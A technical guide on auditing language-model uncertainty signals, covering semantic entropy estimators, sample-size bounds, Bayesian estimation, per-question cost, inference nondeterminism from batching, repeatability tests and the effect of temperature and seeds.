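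### Weighting groups by probability

When a service returns probabilities, an engineer can weight each group by the probabilities of its texts instead of counting answers. Let p(s) be the probability of a complete text s, and count each distinct text once. The weight of group i and the semantic entropy are then:

P_i = (sum of p(s) over texts in group i) / (sum of p(s) over all texts drawn)

SE = −Σ_i P_i log P_i

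Suppose five draws give "June" three times and "December" twice. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the count-based entropy is 0.67 nats. The weighted version gives 0.53 nats, because rescaling the probabilities of "June" and "December" leaves out July's probability of 0.1, as it did with the truncated list of tokens. The weighted value is further from the true 0.80 nats than the count-based value, even though it uses exact probabilities.

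Farquhar and colleagues replace p(s) with *e* raised to the average log probability per token, so that longer texts don't get lower weights. They concede that this has little theoretical justification, and the resulting weights are no longer the probabilities of the answers. The count-based version performed about as well in their experiments, and it is usually the better choice for an audit because anyone with the list of groups can recompute it by hand.

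"Semantic entropy" also refers to more than one formula. The estimator in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages −log P_i over the groups with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 1.42 nats, which exceeds the maximum possible entropy for three groups, log 3, or 1.10 nats. An auditor should ask which formula each team used before comparing their values.

### Where the methods came from

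Researchers first repeated questions to get more accurate answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled several of these chains, and kept the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that different valid chains lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. The most common answer can therefore be right even if only 30% of the chains reach it, as long as no wrong answer is more common. With 40 samples, this method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The agreement rate is the share of chains that give the most common answer.

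In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales test for hallucination by generating several more passages from the same prompt and scoring each sentence of the original by how consistent it is with them. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, lists several ways to make the comparison, including text similarity, question answering, word sequences, entailment and prompting a language model. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, with a factuality label for each sentence. Prompting a language model worked best but was computationally heavy, because each sentence must be checked against each extra passage. An eight-sentence passage with ten extra samples would need 80 checks.

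Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy the same year. They sampled ten answers from OPT, an open model from Meta, for each of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for simply counting the distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. The grading was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a fairly low threshold.

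Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature* in 2024, aimed at arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They tested six models (Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion) on 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SVAMP, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences) and NQ-Open (real Google searches).

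For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one answer at temperature 0.1 to grade. GPT-4 compared the graded answer with the reference, and GPT-3.5 judged entailment among the ten. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC values were:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it alternatives | 0.698 |
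| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state and graded answers | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore raised AUROC by about 0.10 over plain entropy. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Farquhar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the graded errors also include ones the model makes consistently. They withheld the source passages that come with some datasets because the models made too few errors with them. The figures therefore apply to answers from memory and are weaker evidence about a system that answers from supplied documents.

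The test on paragraphs used GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, split into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's uncertainty score was the count-based entropy over the three answers plus the original claim, averaged over the six questions. This score performed better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it alternative answers. Most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions. To handle refusals, the procedure set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided".

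Very small models may behave differently. Cherif drew five answers per question from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found an AUROC of 0.638 for agreement between answers. Semantic entropy was higher for correct answers, the reverse of the expected pattern. The study had only 600 question-answer pairs, but Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal on ReClor.

### What K answers can and cannot reveal

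Suppose a model gives a rival answer with probability 0.1. The chance that none of K independent samples contains it is 0.9^K, which is 59% for five samples, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty.

The same arithmetic gives an exact binomial bound for a run of matching answers. If other answers have a combined probability of r, the chance of K matches in a row is (1 − r)^K. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

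r = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Matching answers, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the rate of other answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that gives a different answer almost one time in seven could therefore still produce twenty matching answers. The bound applies only to one question under fixed settings, and it limits how often answers differ, not how often they are wrong.

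Agreement below 100% is just as imprecise. If seven of ten answers name June, the exact 95% interval for June's probability runs from 35% to 93%. With 14 of 20 it runs from 46% to 88%, and with 70 of 100 from 60% to 79%. A rule that accepts answers at an agreement rate of 0.7 and rejects them at 0.6 therefore depends on a difference too small to measure with ten samples.

Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is. If three answers are equally likely, the agreement rate should be 0.33, but with five draws the largest group averages 0.56 because at least one answer always appears more often than its expected share. The entropy averages 0.85 nats instead of 1.10.

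McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this bias and borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good-Turing method estimates the share of the probability that the observed groups cover as 1 − f₁/K, where f₁ is the number of groups that contain exactly one answer. In the 7–2–1 example this share is 0.9, which suggests 3/0.9, or about 3.3, meanings in total. The Chao-Shen estimator, a standard entropy correction based on this share, raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. The argument for the correction is that it does better on average, but it overshoots if the model really has only those three answers, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because the original value was then already right.

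McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with one based on how strongly the answers entail each other. They tested the combined estimate on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four datasets, using the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers as a stand-in for the true value. With ten answers, it had a lower mean squared error than the count-based formula in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its errors could still be large. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on BioASQ, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.34 to 0.83; by comparison, the highest entropy the count-based formula can give for ten answers is 2.30.

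Errors of this size make a fixed entropy threshold hard to defend, but they matter less when the score is only used to rank questions. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for ranking. McCabe and colleagues found that the estimated number of meanings, used alone, flagged wrong answers better than most of the other signals they tested.

### A Bayesian estimate from fewer answers

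Count-based entropy is zero when all the answers match, whether there are two or twenty. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) replaces this single value with a probability distribution over possible entropies, given the observed answers.

The method begins with a belief about the model's probabilities for M possible meanings. This belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of shares that sum to one. Before any draws, each meaning gets the same positive weight α. Each answer then adds one to the weight of its meaning. With K answers in total and n_i for meaning i, the expected entropy is:

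E[h] = ψ(K + Mα + 1) − Σ_i ((n_i + α) / (K + Mα)) ψ(n_i + α + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large values. With three possible months and α set to 1, two answers of "June" give an expected entropy of 0.78 nats, ten give 0.47 and twenty give 0.32. The estimate falls as more answers agree, while the count-based value is zero throughout.

Most of the practical gain comes from also using the probabilities of the generated texts. The probability of a meaning is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct texts drawn for it. If one run produces "June" with probability 0.7 and another produces "December" with probability 0.2, those values are lower bounds for the two months, and at most 0.1 remains unassigned. With three possible months, the entropy must then lie between 0.50 and 0.80 nats. Even one answer can be informative, since a text with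 a probability of 0.98 leaves at most 0.02 for all other meanings.

The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the method estimates how often each number occurs from a separate set of prompts and averages over the possibilities. The software keeps drawing answers until the posterior variance of the entropy falls below a chosen limit, so hard questions get more draws than easy ones. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality in this stopping rule.

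Ciosek and his co-authors tested three open models of 3, 7 and 24 billion parameters on four datasets. Averaging their published AUROC values over the 12 combinations gives the following comparison for a fixed number of answers:

| Estimator | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Probability-weighted, no length adjustment | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Probability-weighted, with length adjustment | 0.685 | 0.765 |
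| Bayesian | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian method's advantage over the earlier estimators is substantial with two answers and small with five. When the number of answers could vary by question, it needed on average 59% as many as they did to reach the same AUROC, so about six answers would replace ten.

This saving does not count the answers generated for training. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training prompts per dataset with 100 answers each, or 20,000 answers for every combination of model and dataset. At a saving of about four answers per question, a team that copied this set-up would have to process roughly 5,000 questions to make up for the training answers. A smaller training set might be enough, and it needs no correctness labels. The method requires text probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

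### The cost per question

The table below gives the number of answers generated in addition to the one the user receives. A comparison is one decision about whether two texts mean the same thing. For SelfCheckGPT, it is instead a check of one sentence against one extra passage.

| Method | Extra answers | Comparisons | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate on extracted answers | K | Simple text matching | Text |
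| SelfCheckGPT | n passages | n per sentence | Text |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 10 | 9 to 45 | Text |
| Probability-weighted semantic entropy | 10 | 9 to 45 | Text and probabilities |
| Bayesian estimate | About 6 on average | About 5 to 15 | Text and probabilities |
| Semantic entropy for one claim in a biography | 18 | 18 to 36 | Text |

Generation usually takes most of the compute, because the entailment model can be much smaller than the model under test. The requests can run in parallel, so the user's wait need not grow with K. Biographies take more compute because the sampling is repeated for every claim. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' study averaged about seven claims each, so each biography required roughly 130 extra answers, plus the calls to extract the claims and write the questions.

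Repeated answers often begin with the same words, so some of the computation can be reused. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, found that over 70% of answer pairs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model shared an opening. Their software stores the scores computed for earlier answers and reuses them while a new answer follows the same text. It also lowers the temperature for tokens that seem unimportant, so that more of the text repeats. Together these made generation up to three times faster with no loss of AUROC. Unlike reusing scores, lowering the temperature changes the sampling, so the binomial bounds above would then apply to the altered settings and not to the model as users encounter it.

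Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predict semantic entropy without generating repeated answers in daily use. They draw ten answers to each training question, label the question's semantic entropy as high or low, and train a simple classifier to predict that label from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Once trained, the classifier needs only one answer, and one version works before the model has written anything. The classifier was less accurate than full sampling in their tests, and it requires access to the model's internals. An auditor also gets only a predicted entropy, with no set of answers to regroup or recount.

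## Sending the same request twice: what can be fixed and what still varies

Answers sampled with different seeds are expected to differ. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so two identical requests to the same model should return identical text. On commercial services they often don't, and the token probabilities also vary. Any signal computed from those probabilities therefore has measurement error, whether or not it predicts mistakes.

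### How other people's traffic changes an answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, then does the same with the second 4 and ends at 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and each token requires billions of additions.

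For a given input, the operations that a language model uses to generate text add their numbers in a fixed order, but that order can change with the number of requests being processed together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, argues against the popular explanation that the order of additions varies because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish unpredictably. He repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

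A server groups requests from different users into a batch to keep the GPU busy. Each operation runs as a kernel, a GPU program that divides the work among the cores. In a large batch, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts and combine the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result.

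Batch invariance means that a request gets the same numerical result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Many standard kernels lack this property. The server as a whole may still be deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but a customer controls only one request in the set and cannot see how many others are in the batch, which can vary with the time of day.

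The resulting shift in a token's score is usually too small to change the text. With greedy decoding, it does so only when the top two tokens are so close that the shift reverses their order. Sampling can still vary even with a fixed seed. In the winter question, the model answers "June" when the random draw is below 0.7. If the seed produces a draw of 0.83, a shift of 0.001 in June's probability changes nothing. If the draw is 0.6995, lowering that probability from 0.700 to 0.699 changes the answer from "June" to "December".

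A single changed token can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again under a load of six requests per second, with 512 tokens per answer. In most cases, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched completely. For most requests, the second difference came almost immediately after the first. Some of this may be due to a shift in position, because a single extra word moves every later token by one place.

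### Two ways to force a repeat

He also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters. He set the temperature to 0 and generated 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words giving Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the answers. An auditor who compared raw texts would report an agreement rate of 7.8%, while one who compared birthplaces would report 100%, because Queens is part of New York City. The experiment used a single prompt, so its count of 80 distinct answers can't be treated as typical.

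He then replaced the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This guarantee covers one hardware and software set-up, and a different GPU or software version may still give different numbers.

Making the software batch-invariant slowed it down. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 with a better attention kernel. He had not tried hard to optimize the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same kernels, for another serving program, SGLang. Gond and colleagues timed that mode on eight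 workloads and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than SGLang's normal mode.

A further drawback is that one demanding customer slows everybody down. With eleven requests running together, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second normally, but 415 if just one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks their output afterwards:

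1. Generate a window of tokens, say 64, in the usual way.
2. Run the same model over the window again in a single pass of fixed size. Most kernels keep the same order of additions when the input size is the same, so this pass gives the same result every time.
3. If the two versions match, release the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, keep the tokens before the first mismatch, take the checking pass's token at that point, discard the rest and continue from there.
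5. In either case, replace the intermediate values stored during step 1 with those from the checking pass, so that old rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Checking is fast because a GPU can process a window of known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. The system checks only requests that require repeatability. In the eleven-request example, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request required repeatability, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the eighth. The worst case was a set of long scientific papers, where 4,096 requests caused 3,351 rollbacks and the system recomputed 11% of the tokens. All of these tests used one 8-billion-parameter model, so the overhead could differ for much larger models.

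Probabilities from the fast pass still vary with traffic even when the released text stays the same. An engineer who wants repeatable entropy values in an audit log should therefore take them from the checking pass.

### How far the probabilities move

Text comparisons miss most of the variation, because a probability can shift without changing the chosen token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, with batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each configuration, they ran ten multiple-choice questions 50 times, batched with other randomly chosen questions. They compared the ten most likely tokens at each step and stopped at the first step where any run diverged, so every comparison had the same preceding text.

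About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.0001 across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 0.05. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and largest between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract gives 0.1 to 0.9). The 90% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because most tokens in a top-ten list have probabilities close to 0. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across all four models, all four GPUs, and Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

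The batch size was constant within each set of runs, but the number of tokens in the batch probably still varied because the neighbouring questions differed in length. This would make the results consistent with He's account.

Fu and colleagues trace the pattern to softmax. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every probability level, but softmax passes on much more of that variation in the middle of the range. With two candidate tokens, a small shift δ in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by approximately

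Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ

For δ = 0.1, the probability changes by 0.025 when p is 0.5 and by only 0.001 when p is 0.99. The log probability changes by (1 − p)δ, so for a token with a probability of 0.01 it changes by about 0.1, even though the probability itself barely changes. Surprisal is therefore least repeatable for improbable tokens, where it is highest.

When the same request is sent twice, entropy is most repeatable at near-ties, where the text is most likely to change, and least repeatable when one token leads by roughly four to one. Suppose there are two candidate tokens and the probability of one drifts over a range of 0.05, which is about the most that Fu and colleagues usually saw. Near a tie, as that probability goes from 0.475 to 0.525, the entropy varies by only about 0.001 nats, because it peaks at 0.5 and has the same value at both ends. Going from 0.775 to 0.825 lowers the entropy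 from 0.53 to 0.46 nats.

In the winter question, June's probability might drift between 0.675 and 0.725, with December's falling as June's rises. The entropy would then range from 0.83 down to 0.77. If a company flags answers with an entropy above 0.80, the same answer to the same question could pass in one run and fail in the next. Drift this large is rare, and it matters only for answers near the threshold. A ranking of a thousand answers by entropy would hardly change, but the outcome of a dispute about a single answer might depend on the drift.

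Averaging entropy over an answer reduces the effect of variation at any single token. If the entropy of one token in a twenty-token answer varies by 0.06 nats between runs, the mean entropy changes by only 0.003 nats, while the peak entropy can change by the full 0.06. Once two runs choose different tokens, their later entropies are computed on different text, so both the mean and the peak may differ much more.

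Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how exposed an answer is to variation between runs, by counting its mid-range probabilities. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also ran each model on a single GPU, which they regard as the best case because splitting a model across several GPUs can add further variation. Most large commercial models are surely split this way.

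### What repeated runs have found

The first systematic measurements came before most of this explanation. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. They measured the share of questions for which all ten raw texts were identical and the share for which all ten extracted answers were the same. The results below are for GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt.

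| Task | All ten texts identical | All ten answers identical | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 46% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 69% |

On the first two tasks, the wording varied but the answers hardly changed. On college mathematics, the answers changed for half the questions. GPT-4o got 88% of those questions right in at least one of the ten runs but only 44% right in every run. Across all the models and tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. Longer outputs tended to agree less across runs, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie.

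Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because outside companies hosted the models. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without any speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 was also more stable than the shared version, perhaps because no other customers were using it. Both results are consistent with the batching explanation. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current services.

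Newer studies find the same problem to very different degrees. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, and in about 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) had models write the same code 50 times under each of three prompts, which differed in where the tests should go, and counted the distinct files:

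| Model | Tests inline | Tests in same file | Tests in separate file |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNJ-1 (run locally) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium | 50 | 48 | 42 |

Mistral Medium almost never produced the same output twice, while the local model nearly always did. Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied here, although it had been perfectly repeatable with other prompts in the study's main experiments, so a vendor's demonstration on one prompt is poor evidence about another. The counts are based on file hashes, which change if a single space differs, so they may overstate the differences in what the code does.

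RNJ-1's first run was also odd. It produced 2,341 tokens and all 73 requested tests, but later runs settled at about 870 tokens and 34 tests. Anyone who saw only the first output would have greatly overrated the system.

A model's benchmark score can stay steady while its individual answers change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times, sampling at a temperature of 0.3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same letter at least nine times on only 79% of questions, yet its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, because newly correct answers nearly offset newly wrong ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was that consistent on 98% of questions. Sampling caused most of this variation, so these figures aren't comparable with those for temperature 0.

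### What a customer can control

Someone who runs an open model on their own server can fix the weights, the software version, the seed and the kernels, and can log the full set of probabilities. A customer of a commercial service can control and log only what the provider exposes. According to Hydari and Iqbal, fixing the seed usually can't remove variation that arises in a managed service's computation.

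Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The table combines their findings with later tests of individual services. The dates refer to the evidence, and providers can change these controls at any time. Where a control is marked "unconfirmed", an auditor should send a test request and check the provider's current documentation before relying on it.

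| Service | Log probabilities | Seed | Temperature | Version identifier | Signals available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several models, including GPT-4.1 (2025) | Offered (2024) | Works on GPT-4o-mini (January 2026) | Model name (September 2026), system fingerprint (2024) | Surprisal, gap and truncated entropy on some models; repeated answers |
| xAI | All available models (2025) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Model name (September 2026) | Surprisal, gap, truncated entropy; repeated answers |
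| Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Set to 0 on Claude 4.5 models (April 2026) | Model name (September 2026) | Repeated answers |
| Google (Gemini) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Model name (September 2026) | Repeated answers |
| Mistral | Open models on some hosts (2025) | Unconfirmed | Set to 0 on Mistral Medium (April 2026) | "Latest" alias only (September 2026) | Repeated answers; token signals on some hosts |
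| DeepSeek | Open models on some hosts (2025) | Unconfirmed | Ignored by its reasoning model (June 2026) | Unconfirmed | Repeated answers; token signals on some hosts |
| Own server, open model | All tokens | Yes | Yes | Exact weights and software | All |

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation as saying that setting the temperature causes no error but has no effect. The paper also reports sending the same reasoning prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature 0. Both final answers gave the same correct value, but the derivations differed token by token. A log that records "temperature 0" for this model correctly shows what was requested, but misleadingly suggests that the setting affected the computation. An auditor without access to the model's internals can test the setting by sending the same prompt repeatedly at 0 and at a high value. If both settings produce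 about the same number of distinct texts, the service probably ignores the temperature.

The model name returned with a response lets an auditor confirm the label, but not the build behind it. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made 200 calls to each of several services on 1 September 2026 and recorded the model name in every response. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral each returned the requested name in all 200 calls. Mistral's label, "mistral-large-latest", does not specify a version.

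*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites 2024 documentation in which OpenAI offered a system fingerprint and a seed to help customers track changes, but warned that identical requests might still give slightly different outputs. Even a perfect identifier would not remove the variation caused by batching. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, deals with the remaining uncertainty by running the methods it compares on the same day, using a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and repeating its main result with an open model. These precautions take little effort, so audits should generally include them.

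### A repeatability test

A customer can't hold everything constant between requests, so they have to measure the variation that remains. The test below needs only the access that the signal already requires.

1. **Choose the prompts.** Take several dozen from real use, including some long answers and some whose signal lies near the company's threshold. Repeatability depends on the prompt, so one or two will not do.
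2. **Freeze the request.** Save the exact text, model name and settings, and send the same bytes each time.
3. **Spread out the repeats.** Send each request about 50 times over a working day. Fifty calls in one minute may all meet similar traffic. Keep the first run after any restart and report it separately.
4. **Compare the texts.** Count the distinct texts, the share that match the most common one, and the share with the same extracted answer. Note the position of the first differing token.
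5. **Compare the signal.** For individual tokens, use only the steps before any run diverges. For a whole-answer score such as mean or peak entropy, use every run, because that is the number the company will act on.
6. **Compare the decisions.** Count how often each request falls on either side of the threshold.

If the service is meant to sample, every request needs the same seed. Without a fixed seed, the test measures sampling and numerical variation together, and an outside auditor can't separate them.

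Fifty identical texts don't prove that the run will always repeat. By the binomial bound for matching answers, up to 5.8% of runs could still produce a different text, assuming the calls are independent. A service can also pass the test without being repeatable if it returns a stored answer. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because such services may keep hidden caches. Log probabilities that match to the last digit all day could come from batch-invariant kernels or from a cache, so the auditor should ask which.

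Both the standard deviation and the range of the signal are worth reporting. The range tends to widen with more runs, so it means little without the number of runs. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, but it is imprecise with few runs. By Fu and colleagues' formula, its standard error is about 10% of its value for 50 runs and 24% for ten.

Another option is to average the probabilities over several calls. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of AI cheating on exercises, does this for the first token of an answer, after adding up the probabilities of variants of the same word, such as "June" with and without a leading space. It also calculates a cautious lower bound on the true average by subtracting √(log(1/η)/(2K)) from the observed one, where K is the number of calls and η is the accepted risk of error. For 30 calls and a risk of 5%, that means subtracting 0.22. Because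 the bound holds for any distribution of values, it is far too loose when the values differ by a few hundredths, and the observed spread is more useful in that case.

To compare two sets of repeats, for example from two hosts of the same open model, an engineer can use the permutation test that Chauvin and colleagues apply to log probabilities. They had seen that GPT-4.1's log probabilities for a one-letter prompt fluctuated around an average over two weeks in August 2025, so simply checking for equal values would raise constant false alarms. The test averages each token's log probability within each set and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets:

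S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|

Here n is the number of tokens that appear in the returned lists, and ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are the averages for token i. The software then pools all the responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes S for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the two sets probably come from different systems. Ten responses per set were enough to detect many small, deliberate changes to open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with an average AUROC of 0.915. The same test can reveal unannounced changes to a service over time.

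An entry in the resulting record might read: *winter question, 50 runs between 09:00 and 17:00, seed fixed; 41 identical texts, first difference at token 6; "June" in all 50; entropy at the month 0.77 to 0.83, standard deviation 0.01; above the 0.80 threshold in 21 runs.* An auditor can rely on the answer being the same tomorrow if the system hasn't changed, but can't rely on the flag, because a repeat run would reverse it almost half the time. The company should report that this answer is too close to the threshold to classify, or average its entropy over several runs before applying the threshold.

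## How temperature, seeds and protocol choices change the result

A repeatability test keeps a company's settings fixed and measures what still varies. But other reasonable settings can make an unstable answer look stable or a useful signal look useless.

### Temperature and the word "stable"

At temperature 1, the model in the winter question gives "June" a probability of 0.7, "December" 0.2 and "July" 0.1. Suppose an engineer asks five times with different seeds and calls the answer stable if she gets "June" every time. The chance of that is June's probability raised to the fifth power:

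| Temperature | Probability of "June" | Five samples all "June" | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 4% | 5 |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 62% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 92% | 179 |

The model and the question are the same in every row, but the answer will usually fail her test at temperature 1 and nearly always pass it at 0.3. A claim that an answer is stable is therefore meaningless without the temperature. At temperature 1, a rival answer would probably appear within nine samples, but at 0.3 the same answer might not appear in more than a hundred.

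An auditor can convert the frequencies of single-token answers from one temperature to another. If a model picks one option r times as often as another at temperature T, it would pick it r^T times as often at temperature 1. Pinhanez and colleagues, for example, sampled multiple-choice letters at temperature 0.3. If a model choosing between two letters picks one 90% of the time at that temperature, it picks that letter 9 times as often as the other. At temperature 1, it would pick it 9^0.3, or about 1.9, times as often, which is only 66% of the time.

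Longer answers do not convert this way, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Suppose the correct answer is June, and the model opens with "June" with probability 0.4 and "It starts in" with probability 0.6. After "It starts in", the next word is "December" with probability 0.55 and "June" with probability 0.45. At temperature 1, 67% of the answers name June. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 makes the wrong answer the most common, with 53% naming December, and greedy decoding gives December every time.

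To measure how much answers vary for users, an auditor should sample at the temperature those users get. Temperature 1 is better for measuring the model's own uncertainty, because it leaves the model's probabilities unscaled.

### Whether another temperature detects more errors

A low temperature hides disagreement between repeated answers, and a high one may make correct answers vary as well as wrong ones. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found no single best value. They trained a classifier on graded examples to score repeated answers using both token probabilities and differences in meaning.

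On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the classifier's AUROC was highest (0.700) at temperature 0.5 and fell to 0.461, slightly worse than guessing, at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to its highest value, 0.706, at 1.2. As the temperature rose, the share of HotpotQA questions whose answers all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79%, so more questions had disagreement to measure. Many AmbigQA questions have several acceptable answers, so extra variety often doesn't indicate an error, which may be why the higher temperature hurt detection there.

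Each dataset had only about 200 questions, and the 95% intervals for such classifiers were roughly 0.2 wide in the main runs at temperature 1, so the gain on HotpotQA could be chance. The drop on AmbigQA is less likely to be chance, although comparing the best and worst of five temperatures exaggerates it. Varying the number of answers between three and twenty produced no consistent gain either. There is no good reason to copy a temperature from a paper on a different task.

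### Running the evaluation again with new seeds

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated their evaluation with three seeds, drawing ten answers per question at temperature 1. For Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC of three signals based on agreement between answers had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.033 across seeds. For copies of the model fine-tuned on similar questions, the standard deviation reached 0.082. A gain of 0.02 in AUROC measured with a single seed may therefore be luck. These standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds.

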